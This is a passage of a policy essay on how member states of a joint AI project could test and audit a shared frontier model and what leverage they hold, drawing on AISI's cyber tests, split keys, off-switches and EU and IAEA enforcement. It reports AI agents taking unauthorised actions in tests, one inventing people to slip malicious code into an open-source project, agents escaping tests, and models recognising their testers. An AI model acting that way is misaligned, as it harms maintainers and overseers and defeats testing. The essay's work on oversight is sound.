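Judging a model's safety depends mostly on tests, which inspectors can run on site and discuss with the people who built the model. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. Inspectors with access to logs of ordinary use could also look for cases where the model behaved worse than its tests predicted.

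Access to the training data may help an inspector most in finding hidden behaviour. An inspector can also ask who had permission to add data, and when. A careful insider would leave little evidence, so an inspection that finds nothing should reduce a member's suspicion but not end it.

The weakest point of this arrangement is that the host can still shut the inspectors out. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. An expulsion would at least warn the members, who could respond by stopping their use of the model and withholding their next payment. Members with a resident team would get that warning almost immediately, while members who relied on two scheduled visits a year might not learn for months that the host would refuse the next one.

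## Testing by the members' safety institutes

A member's safety institute can query the shared model from its own country, whereas a host can expel inspectors from its premises. In this arrangement, called delegated testing, a government leaves the technical judgement to a specialist body and relies on its findings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test companies' models this way. Because they work under voluntary agreements, members can learn the method from their experience, but not how a host would behave under a treaty.

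### Three ways to divide the work

Each institute could test the model for itself. Japan's institute, for example, would ask the model its own classified questions without relying on anyone else's results. But the host would have to support eight separate teams, all using a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and members without specialists would learn little.

One institute could test the model for all members. Fewer outsiders would then learn ways around the safeguards, but any mistakes the institute made would affect the other members too. Britain came close to this role in April 2026, when its AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work. Those countries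 had not commissioned the test and could not choose what it covered.

Several institutes could also test together. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks.

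Joint or repeated tests catch more only if the institutes use different methods. Suppose each institute has a 40% chance of missing a particular danger. If three institutes use independent methods, the chance that all three miss it is about 6%. If they use the same software and similar questions, it could be close to 40%. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Common software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it can affect every institute's tests.

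### What an institute receives

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show what an institute can find out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

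The harder test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provides little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment itself.

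AISI's test networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access to them. A member could not conclude from this result that the model could break into a bank.

Measuring this kind of danger requires more access than a customer has. In its cyber tests, AISI had the companies' filters switched off and let the models reach the internet, because it wanted to know the most they could do. Anthropic also supplied pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which Kirk, Souly and colleagues used in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. One test gave the model opportunities to sabotage research. Another placed it partway through an act of sabotage and measured whether it continued.

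Companies do not all provide the same access. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested four models, with the full written reasoning available for Anthropic's three but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. The study also examined whether models could tell a test from real use, and written reasoning can offer clues to this. Members of a joint project would want the same access to every version so that they could compare each one with the next.

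The institutes have sometimes received more than query access to a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with early safeguards, internal security information and systems at several stages of development. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Most of what the institutes receive belongs to the lowest of the three levels of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but the internal information goes somewhat beyond it.

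These results can go out of date quickly. In May 2026, only a month after the April result, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, still under the same name. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A member relying on the April result would have thought the model could not finish "Cooling Tower".

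### Why two institutes can get different answers

Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing through a network they founded in November 2024. AISI lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and the UK became its coordinator.

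The network's first joint exercise showed that tests of the same model can give different results. American, British and Singaporean testers examined an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in the testers' methods affected the results, as did optimisations that make the model cheaper to run.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise that tested AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and its subjects included fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Tests of agents leave more room for disagreement than lists of questions do, because an agent takes many steps and testers must decide how long to let it continue. AISI has since found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes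 its measured ability. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so an institute that set the limit at 10 million would probably have rated the model as less capable.

Results can also differ by chance. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and two institutes each give it ten attempts, there is about a 22% chance that their success counts will differ by three or more. The rise from three successes to six between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. The newer checkpoint's success at "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the model had improved.

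Institutes also make mistakes when they set up tests. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a simulated network with much stronger defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The test would have been harder if the router had been set up correctly.

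The network published guidance in July 2026 on automated tests, in which software scores the answers. The scorer is often a language model, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Two institutes using different scoring models might give the same reply different marks.

Members of a joint project could check whether their tests give consistent results by first running the same tests on a public model. If their results agreed within the limits of chance, a later disagreement about the shared model would be worth investigating. The host might be giving the institutes different versions. The model might also detect which member was testing it and answer that member differently, which could be a sign of a hidden loyalty.

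### How foreign testers lost access in 2026

In June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, a US order made Anthropic switch off its newest models for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order to national security concerns and a dispute over a suspected way around the model's safeguards. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, and the Commerce Department did not lift the last restrictions until 30 June.

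G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian that month and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the US access to advanced American models. Japan Today reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that somebody could shut it off at any moment.

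Macron's argument depends on customers being able to switch to another supplier. Members of a joint project would have less freedom, since they would have paid for the model in advance and might have promised not to train a rival. They could still threaten to withhold the next payment. The G7 scheme's partners would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences, which is a different purpose from auditing. A government can use a model every day without being allowed to switch off its filters and test it for faults.

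Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American bodies had, and that this had never happened before with a major model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

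Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Bloomberg reported that it gave AISI no explanation either, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a letter published that month, in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic also said it was working to widen access. Ticong points out that this is puzzling because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet AISI had tested it.

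AISI could not make up for the loss by testing the public version, Fable 5.1, because its guardrails block the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that an institute most needs to examine.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that later in September the White House asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

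Britain regained access after 17 days. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. By early December AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had worked with a pre-release version.

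After the September refusals, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, predicted more of them and thought Britain could not base its AI strategy on AISI for longer than two years. The British government pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The October reversal supports the government's view for now. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so companies could refuse it access again.

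A treaty could give members the right that AISI lacks. The host would probably still want its own agency to test each version first, and the members could agree to this if the treaty set a maximum delay. Without one, the host could prolong a review so that only its own ministries could use the model.

### When one state accepts another's test

If members cannot all test everything, each has to decide whose results to accept. Governments already do this for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. About thirty of them accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which grew out of a 1998 agreement between the US, Canada, France, Germany and the UK. A licensed laboratory tests the product against a shared standard, and a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About half of these governments issue certificates,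 and the rest only accept them.

The standard has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the evaluator examined the product more closely, not that the product is more secure.

| Assurance level | What the evaluator examines | Who accepts the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The product's behaviour and an outline of its design | All members |
| 3–4 | More of the design and, at level 4, the source code | All members, but only if the tests follow jointly written requirements |
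| 5–7 | Increasingly formal descriptions of the design, up to mathematical proof | Nobody under this arrangement |

Members used to accept every certificate up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, partly because laboratories in different countries had applied the higher levels inconsistently. They kept level 4 for products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that specialists from several countries write together for one type of product. A member may still reject a certificate if it wants to use the product to protect classified information.

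The general limit falls below the level at which evaluators read source code. The AI equivalent would be for states to accept one another's black-box tests but not their white-box tests. Deeper examinations depend more on the evaluator's judgement and are harder for another state to repeat. Members could reduce this difficulty by writing the tests together, as the protection profiles show. A smaller group of European states also accepted one another's certificates above level 4 for smart cards, where they had built up shared expertise.

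The comparison has limits. A firewall has a list of things it must do, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an advanced AI model could be dangerous. A certificate also applies to one version of a product, and a joint project might update its model every month.

How readily members accept each other's results should depend on what was tested. New Zealand could reasonably accept a British finding on whether the model can help make a pathogen, because the answer does not depend on which country runs the test. It would have less reason to accept a British finding that the model was not secretly loyal to Britain. Members could therefore divide up the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but each would want to run its own tests for secret loyalties, or give them to an institute with no stake in the answer.

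New Zealand may not be allowed to read the questions in a classified British test. Instead of circulating the questions, a joint project could let cleared observers from other members watch the test. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement do something similar when they periodically send specialists to observe one another's certifying bodies at work. The project could also run the questions in an enclave, as Singapore's institute has done with a Google model.

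### People, time and divided interests

Few members would have the resources to test the model alone. Britain's AISI has more than a hundred technical staff, according to a 2026 speech by the minister Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, believes it has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. Six of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan belong to the international testing network in their own right. Germany and the Netherlands belong only through the EU, and New Zealand does not belong.

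Smaller members would probably rely on Britain's institute, AISI. It agreed in May 2026 to share research with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety the following month. Relying on AISI might work well if the US hosted the project, because the strongest institute would be outside the host country. If Britain were the host, AISI could hardly act for the other members, and they would need to build up another institute.

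Running a test takes far fewer resources than designing one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" cost $168, but AISI needed an American security company to help build the network and Britain's cybersecurity agency to help review its defences. The test also became obsolete at once. AISI had planned to use it for several months, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An institute with ten specialists could not keep replacing tests that quickly.

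The institutes would also be short of time. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If a joint project copied that window and the host's own agency used the first 17 days, the length of the British hold, the other members would have 13 days left. That is about nine working days, less than half of the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate. If the members tested at the same time as the host, they would have all 30 days, but the host would have to give up going first.

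Testing can be dangerous. Ticong reports that in AISI's cyber tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations. A host could reasonably cite this case for refusing to connect a model without filters to eight foreign test sites. It is safer to run such tests on the host's premises, cut off from the internet, with the institutes supplying the tests and receiving the results.

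Institutes also have reasons to test models leniently. AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. It published its findings about Mythos 5's behaviour only weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Nothing public connects the two events, but an institute in that position could hesitate before publishing its next critical report. AISI also helps companies improve their safeguards, so it may later have to judge defences it recommended. Laboratories that test products under the Common Criteria have a financial conflict of interest, because the manufacturers pay them.

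A joint project would add a conflict of interest, because the members' governments would own shares in the model and would lose money if a finding delayed its release. Foreign policy is another source of conflict. When Kendall announced more cooperation with other countries on AI security, she added that it should not weaken Britain's relationship with the US. Members could protect their institutes by making them independent of the ministries that manage the investment and requiring them to send each result to every member at the same time. A government would then find it hard to suppress a result that embarrassed the host.

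### How far the institutes answer the six questions

The institutes can tell the members more about the model's safety than inspectors or audit devices can, because they have specialists who know what to ask. The institutes need the model's filters switched off, access to early versions and enough time, and the treaty would have to guarantee all three.

An institute that queries a model from abroad cannot tell which weights produced the reply, so members that delegate testing would still need published hashes and sampled rechecks to establish the model's identity.

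Hidden behaviour is hard for the institutes to detect because they mostly work from queries and written reasoning. Models may also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures. A model loyal to its host could behave well whenever it recognised a member's institute. Testing by several institutes still helps, because Japan's and Germany's, for example, would suspect the model of favouring different parties and try different triggers.

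The institutes can say almost nothing about use or completeness, because they see only the model the host offers them. AISI knew it did not have Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had announced the model publicly, but the host of a joint project would not announce a model it meant to hide.

The greatest weakness of testing from abroad is that the host can end it by closing an account. But the member keeps its specialists, tests and earlier results, and can practise on open models in the meantime. If the host restores access, testing can restart quickly. AISI was already evaluating the newest models on the day Britain announced that its access was secure.

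## What members can do with an audit result

Members need some way to respond when they find a fault in the shared model or when the host turns away their auditors. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the host and the members would catch it 80% of the time. The host expects to lose by cheating only if the penalty is worth more than 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. Without a penalty, the host would face only embarrassment even if detection were certain, so better audits would hardly change its decision.

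A member without leverage over the host can still act on an audit result when the harm would come through its own use of the model. If Japan found that the model gave its trade negotiators slanted advice, it could stop using the model for that purpose. That would not protect it if the host's ministries ran the model without filters or trained a stronger one in secret. Audit rights alone are therefore most useful for questions of safety and hidden behaviour. Members also need leverage over the host when the question is how it uses the model or whether it has disclosed all its models.

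Refusing an audit also needs to have a consequence at least as severe as that of a bad finding. If a bad finding delayed a release by six months and a refusal had no consequence, a host with something to hide would refuse.

### Four powers

Members could publish a finding, delay the model's release, stop the machines that run it, or refuse to decrypt its weights. The table applies these powers to MacAskill's plan, in which nine founding states share control and the US holds 52% of the votes.

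| Power | Who could use it | What it would stop | How the host could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding | Any member, if the treaty allowed it | Nothing directly, but it would warn users and other governments | Insist that the details are secret |
| Delaying a release | Any four founders, by withholding consent | Release to the public and to other members | Use the model privately |
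| Stopping the machines | Founders' leaders, through an off-switch | Training and large-scale use | Disconnect the switch or move the weights |
| Withholding decryption | Any four founders | Loading of encrypted weights | Keep a decrypted copy |

The right to publish audit results is the easiest power to grant, because one member can use it alone. But members could not safely publish the details of the worst findings. Describing a way around the safeguards, for example, would help attackers until the host had fixed it. A member could instead publish its verdict with a hash of the full report, which would let it prove later what it had known and when.

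Members can delay a release without any equipment on the host's premises. In Forethought's design, deployment needs the consent of six founders, so four can hold up a release by withholding theirs. The other members could not recall a model after its release, because the US can outvote all of them together. Enforcing the project's agreements would take two thirds of the votes, so a penalty against the US could pass only if the US voted for it.

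Members could avoid this problem by making every permission expire. If the right to run a version lapsed after a year, the host would again need six founders' approval. The treaty would also have to count use by the host's own ministries as deployment, a point the draft leaves open.

### Split keys

The split decryption key in MacAskill's plan gives members a power that does not depend on votes. Any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights and any four could prevent that, but the US alone could do neither.

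The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, threshold secret sharing, in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. For a simple case in which two of three members must agree, it works as follows:

1. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a random number. Suppose the key is 7.
2. Software picks a second random number, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 with each step.
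3. Each member receives one point on the line as its key share. The points after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16.
4. Any two members can put their points together and trace the line back to its start. The members with 10 and 16 see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 a step, so the line started at 7.

The member with 10 cannot work out the key alone, because a line can be drawn from any possible key through its point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every key equally likely to someone with too few shares. To let any six of nine members recover the key, the software uses a curve that takes six points to determine, so five members together learn nothing about the key.

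The method also tolerates the accidental loss of up to three shares. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that four or more would be lost, leaving the weights unreadable, would be about 0.06%.

Members need the encrypted file as well as the key shares, because six members who rebuilt the key could not use it if only the host held the file. Each member could keep an encrypted copy at home, since the file is useless without six shares. Whoever creates the key could secretly keep a copy, so the software that makes and splits the key would have to run on a machine that all nine founders had checked.

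Split keys have limited use because the host has to decrypt a model to run it. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. Once six founders consent, the decrypted weights are in the memory of machines on the host's premises, and a founder that changes its mind cannot undo this by withholding its share. The host could keep the machines running or save a decrypted copy. It might already have saved one during training, because ordinary training produces unencrypted weights.

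Key shares protect idle weights, such as a backup or a finished model awaiting release. They would do little in the scenario MacAskill uses to justify them, in which the US seizes the data centres after creating AGI, because the model would probably already be loaded on the machines.

Enclaves could narrow this gap. The founders would release the key only to an enclave whose attestation they had checked, and only for 30 days at a time. Software in the enclave would then erase the weights unless six founders signed a new permission, so the host would need their consent every month. This would work only if the enclaves could resist their own operator, which existing ones cannot be relied on to do. Training would also have to take place inside enclaves.

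### The off-switch

MacAskill would also fit the project's data centres with off-switches that the leaders of all the founding states could use. He does not say whether one leader could act alone. If any of the nine leaders could, and each had a 1% chance per year of causing a shutdown through a mistake or a hacked account, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 9% per year. If four had to act together, needless shutdowns would be extremely rare, but four governments would have to agree quickly in a real emergency.

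The objection to split keys also applies to the switch, because the host controls the building where the machines are. The host could cut the switch's cable or rewire the power supply. A better design would let the machines run only while they kept receiving signed permissions from the founders, so that cutting the cable would stop them. The host would then have to tamper with the machines themselves, which resident inspectors might notice.

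Stopping the machines does not delete the weights either. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a model of that size can run on about 13 H100s, which a government could easily find elsewhere. The switch would be much more effective against training the next large model or running a great many copies of the current one, because either would take thousands of processors.

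Members have a simpler way to control the half of the computing power that the plan puts outside the US. Japan, for example, could cut the electricity to a data centre on its territory without any special device.

The United States is so far the most likely host, and it has shown that it can switch off leading models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 as proof that Washington can do so overnight. Washington needed no special device, because Anthropic was subject to American law and obeyed. The other founders could not give such an order to an operator in the US.

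If the host refuses an audit, members could also threaten it. MacAskill lists threats that might persuade the US to join, such as refusing to supply processors or chip-making machines, closing markets to American AI, and banning their citizens from working on American projects. Members could make the same threats here. He says many of them seem unlikely today, though he expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close. Cutting off supplies would also take effect slowly, because the host's existing processors would keep working.

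### The European Commission's powers over AI companies

The European Commission can already examine another organisation's model and act on the result. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information a company has supplied does not settle whether it follows the rules, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can fine a company that denies access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

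The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows, on paper, more access than outside evaluators have had so far. That access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and whatever the company's own employees can see. The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logs that would record its tests. Members of a joint project would want both rights, because switching off the logs would also make it harder for the host to learn their questions.

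Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also respond to its findings by requesting that a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, including the use of outside evaluators. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

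In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said her officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that they asked how many incidents had happened and which had taken place in Europe. Both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case a legal duty to report can't make them disclose it.

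Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The EU AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened in internal tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

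The Commission's powers are an improvement even if unused. By May 2026, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments.

Germany and the Netherlands, two of the founders in MacAskill's plan, could gain a second route to an audit through the European Commission if the project sold its model in the EU. But the Commission has leverage only if the company wants to sell there. A host that kept a model for its own ministries would have no European sales to lose, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used solely for defence or national security.

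Using such powers also has political consequences. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway, arguing that "the credibility of the entire regime depends on penalties being used". Members of a joint project would find it harder to impose penalties, because they would be punishing the state that holds the model they depend on.

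### How the IAEA refers a breach

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who must pass it on to the agency's 35-member board (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*). Fisher (2023) explains that the board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the board may suspend the agency's assistance to it.

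The board took this path with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 and, a year later, called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). A joint project that updated its model monthly would have produced about 15 versions in that time.

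The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council did not reopen the sites to inspectors. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) report in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency had had no access to key facilities since Israel and the US attacked Iran. The Iranian side argued that inspections were impossible while the war continued, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). UN penalties are unlikely because Russia and China, Iran's allies, can veto them, according to CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*.

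Members of a US-hosted project would be less able than IAEA members to act on an audit result, because the host has a veto in the Security Council. They would also lack an equivalent of the IAEA's board, where each state has one vote and a majority could act despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Members could ask for a similar rule only for deciding whether the host has broken the agreement, with one vote for each founder and none for the host. Votes on everything else could still be weighted by equity.

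### What governments have asked for in 2026

Governments have recently agreed more about testing than about what should happen after it. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to introduce mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access", and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

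*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission the next day. The US, China, the UK, France and Japan had not signed. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times) notes that the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The signatories proposed no penalty for a company that refuses an evaluator access, and the only response they described to a crossed threshold was a meeting.

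Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public store of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures would help members of a joint project compare results, though the store would exclude findings about weapons.

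The Paris signatories asked for less on outside testing than the September signatories did. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices. They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the internal use that members would worry about most, but the developer would carry out any shutdown.

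Global News describes the declaration as non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the outlet he had nothing against the text, but that such agreements never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up on them. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, four of MacAskill's nine founding countries, signed in Paris. The US did not sign, though a joint project would need its consent most.

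### Vetoes, leaks and an empty right

The host has reasons to resist giving members stronger powers. If the other eight founders split their 15% of the equity evenly, any four would together own 7.5% of the project, yet could block the release of a model after the US had paid more than half its cost. They might do so over a trade dispute unrelated to safety. Split keys would also let six of the other founders rebuild the weights without the US, ending the sole custody that the host wanted.

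The project could protect the host from a leak by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the US holds. The US and five other founders would then have to agree before anyone could read the weights. But the US could also lock the others out permanently, so members would give up their best protection against the host closing the site.

The members' fear that their audit rights would have no effect seems better founded than the host's fear that members would use them to veto the project's decisions. The host would have the machines and a majority of the votes, and the members' technical controls would be weakest once the weights were loaded. But the host is right that a finding should not stop the project automatically. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of an honest host's models and the project released a version every month, the host would have about a 46% chance of being falsely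 accused at least once in a year.

A host's refusal is easier to judge, because the auditors either got the agreed access by the agreed date or did not. An honest host can avoid a breach by letting them in. The treaty could therefore set consequences for refusal that take effect without a vote, such as immediately ending the permission for that version and stopping the members' payments.

A bad finding could trigger a hold of perhaps 30 days while a team from another member repeated the test. If the second team agreed, the founders would vote without the host. If several members requested holds, these would have to run at the same time, because eight in succession would last eight months and could use up the lead the project was meant to secure.
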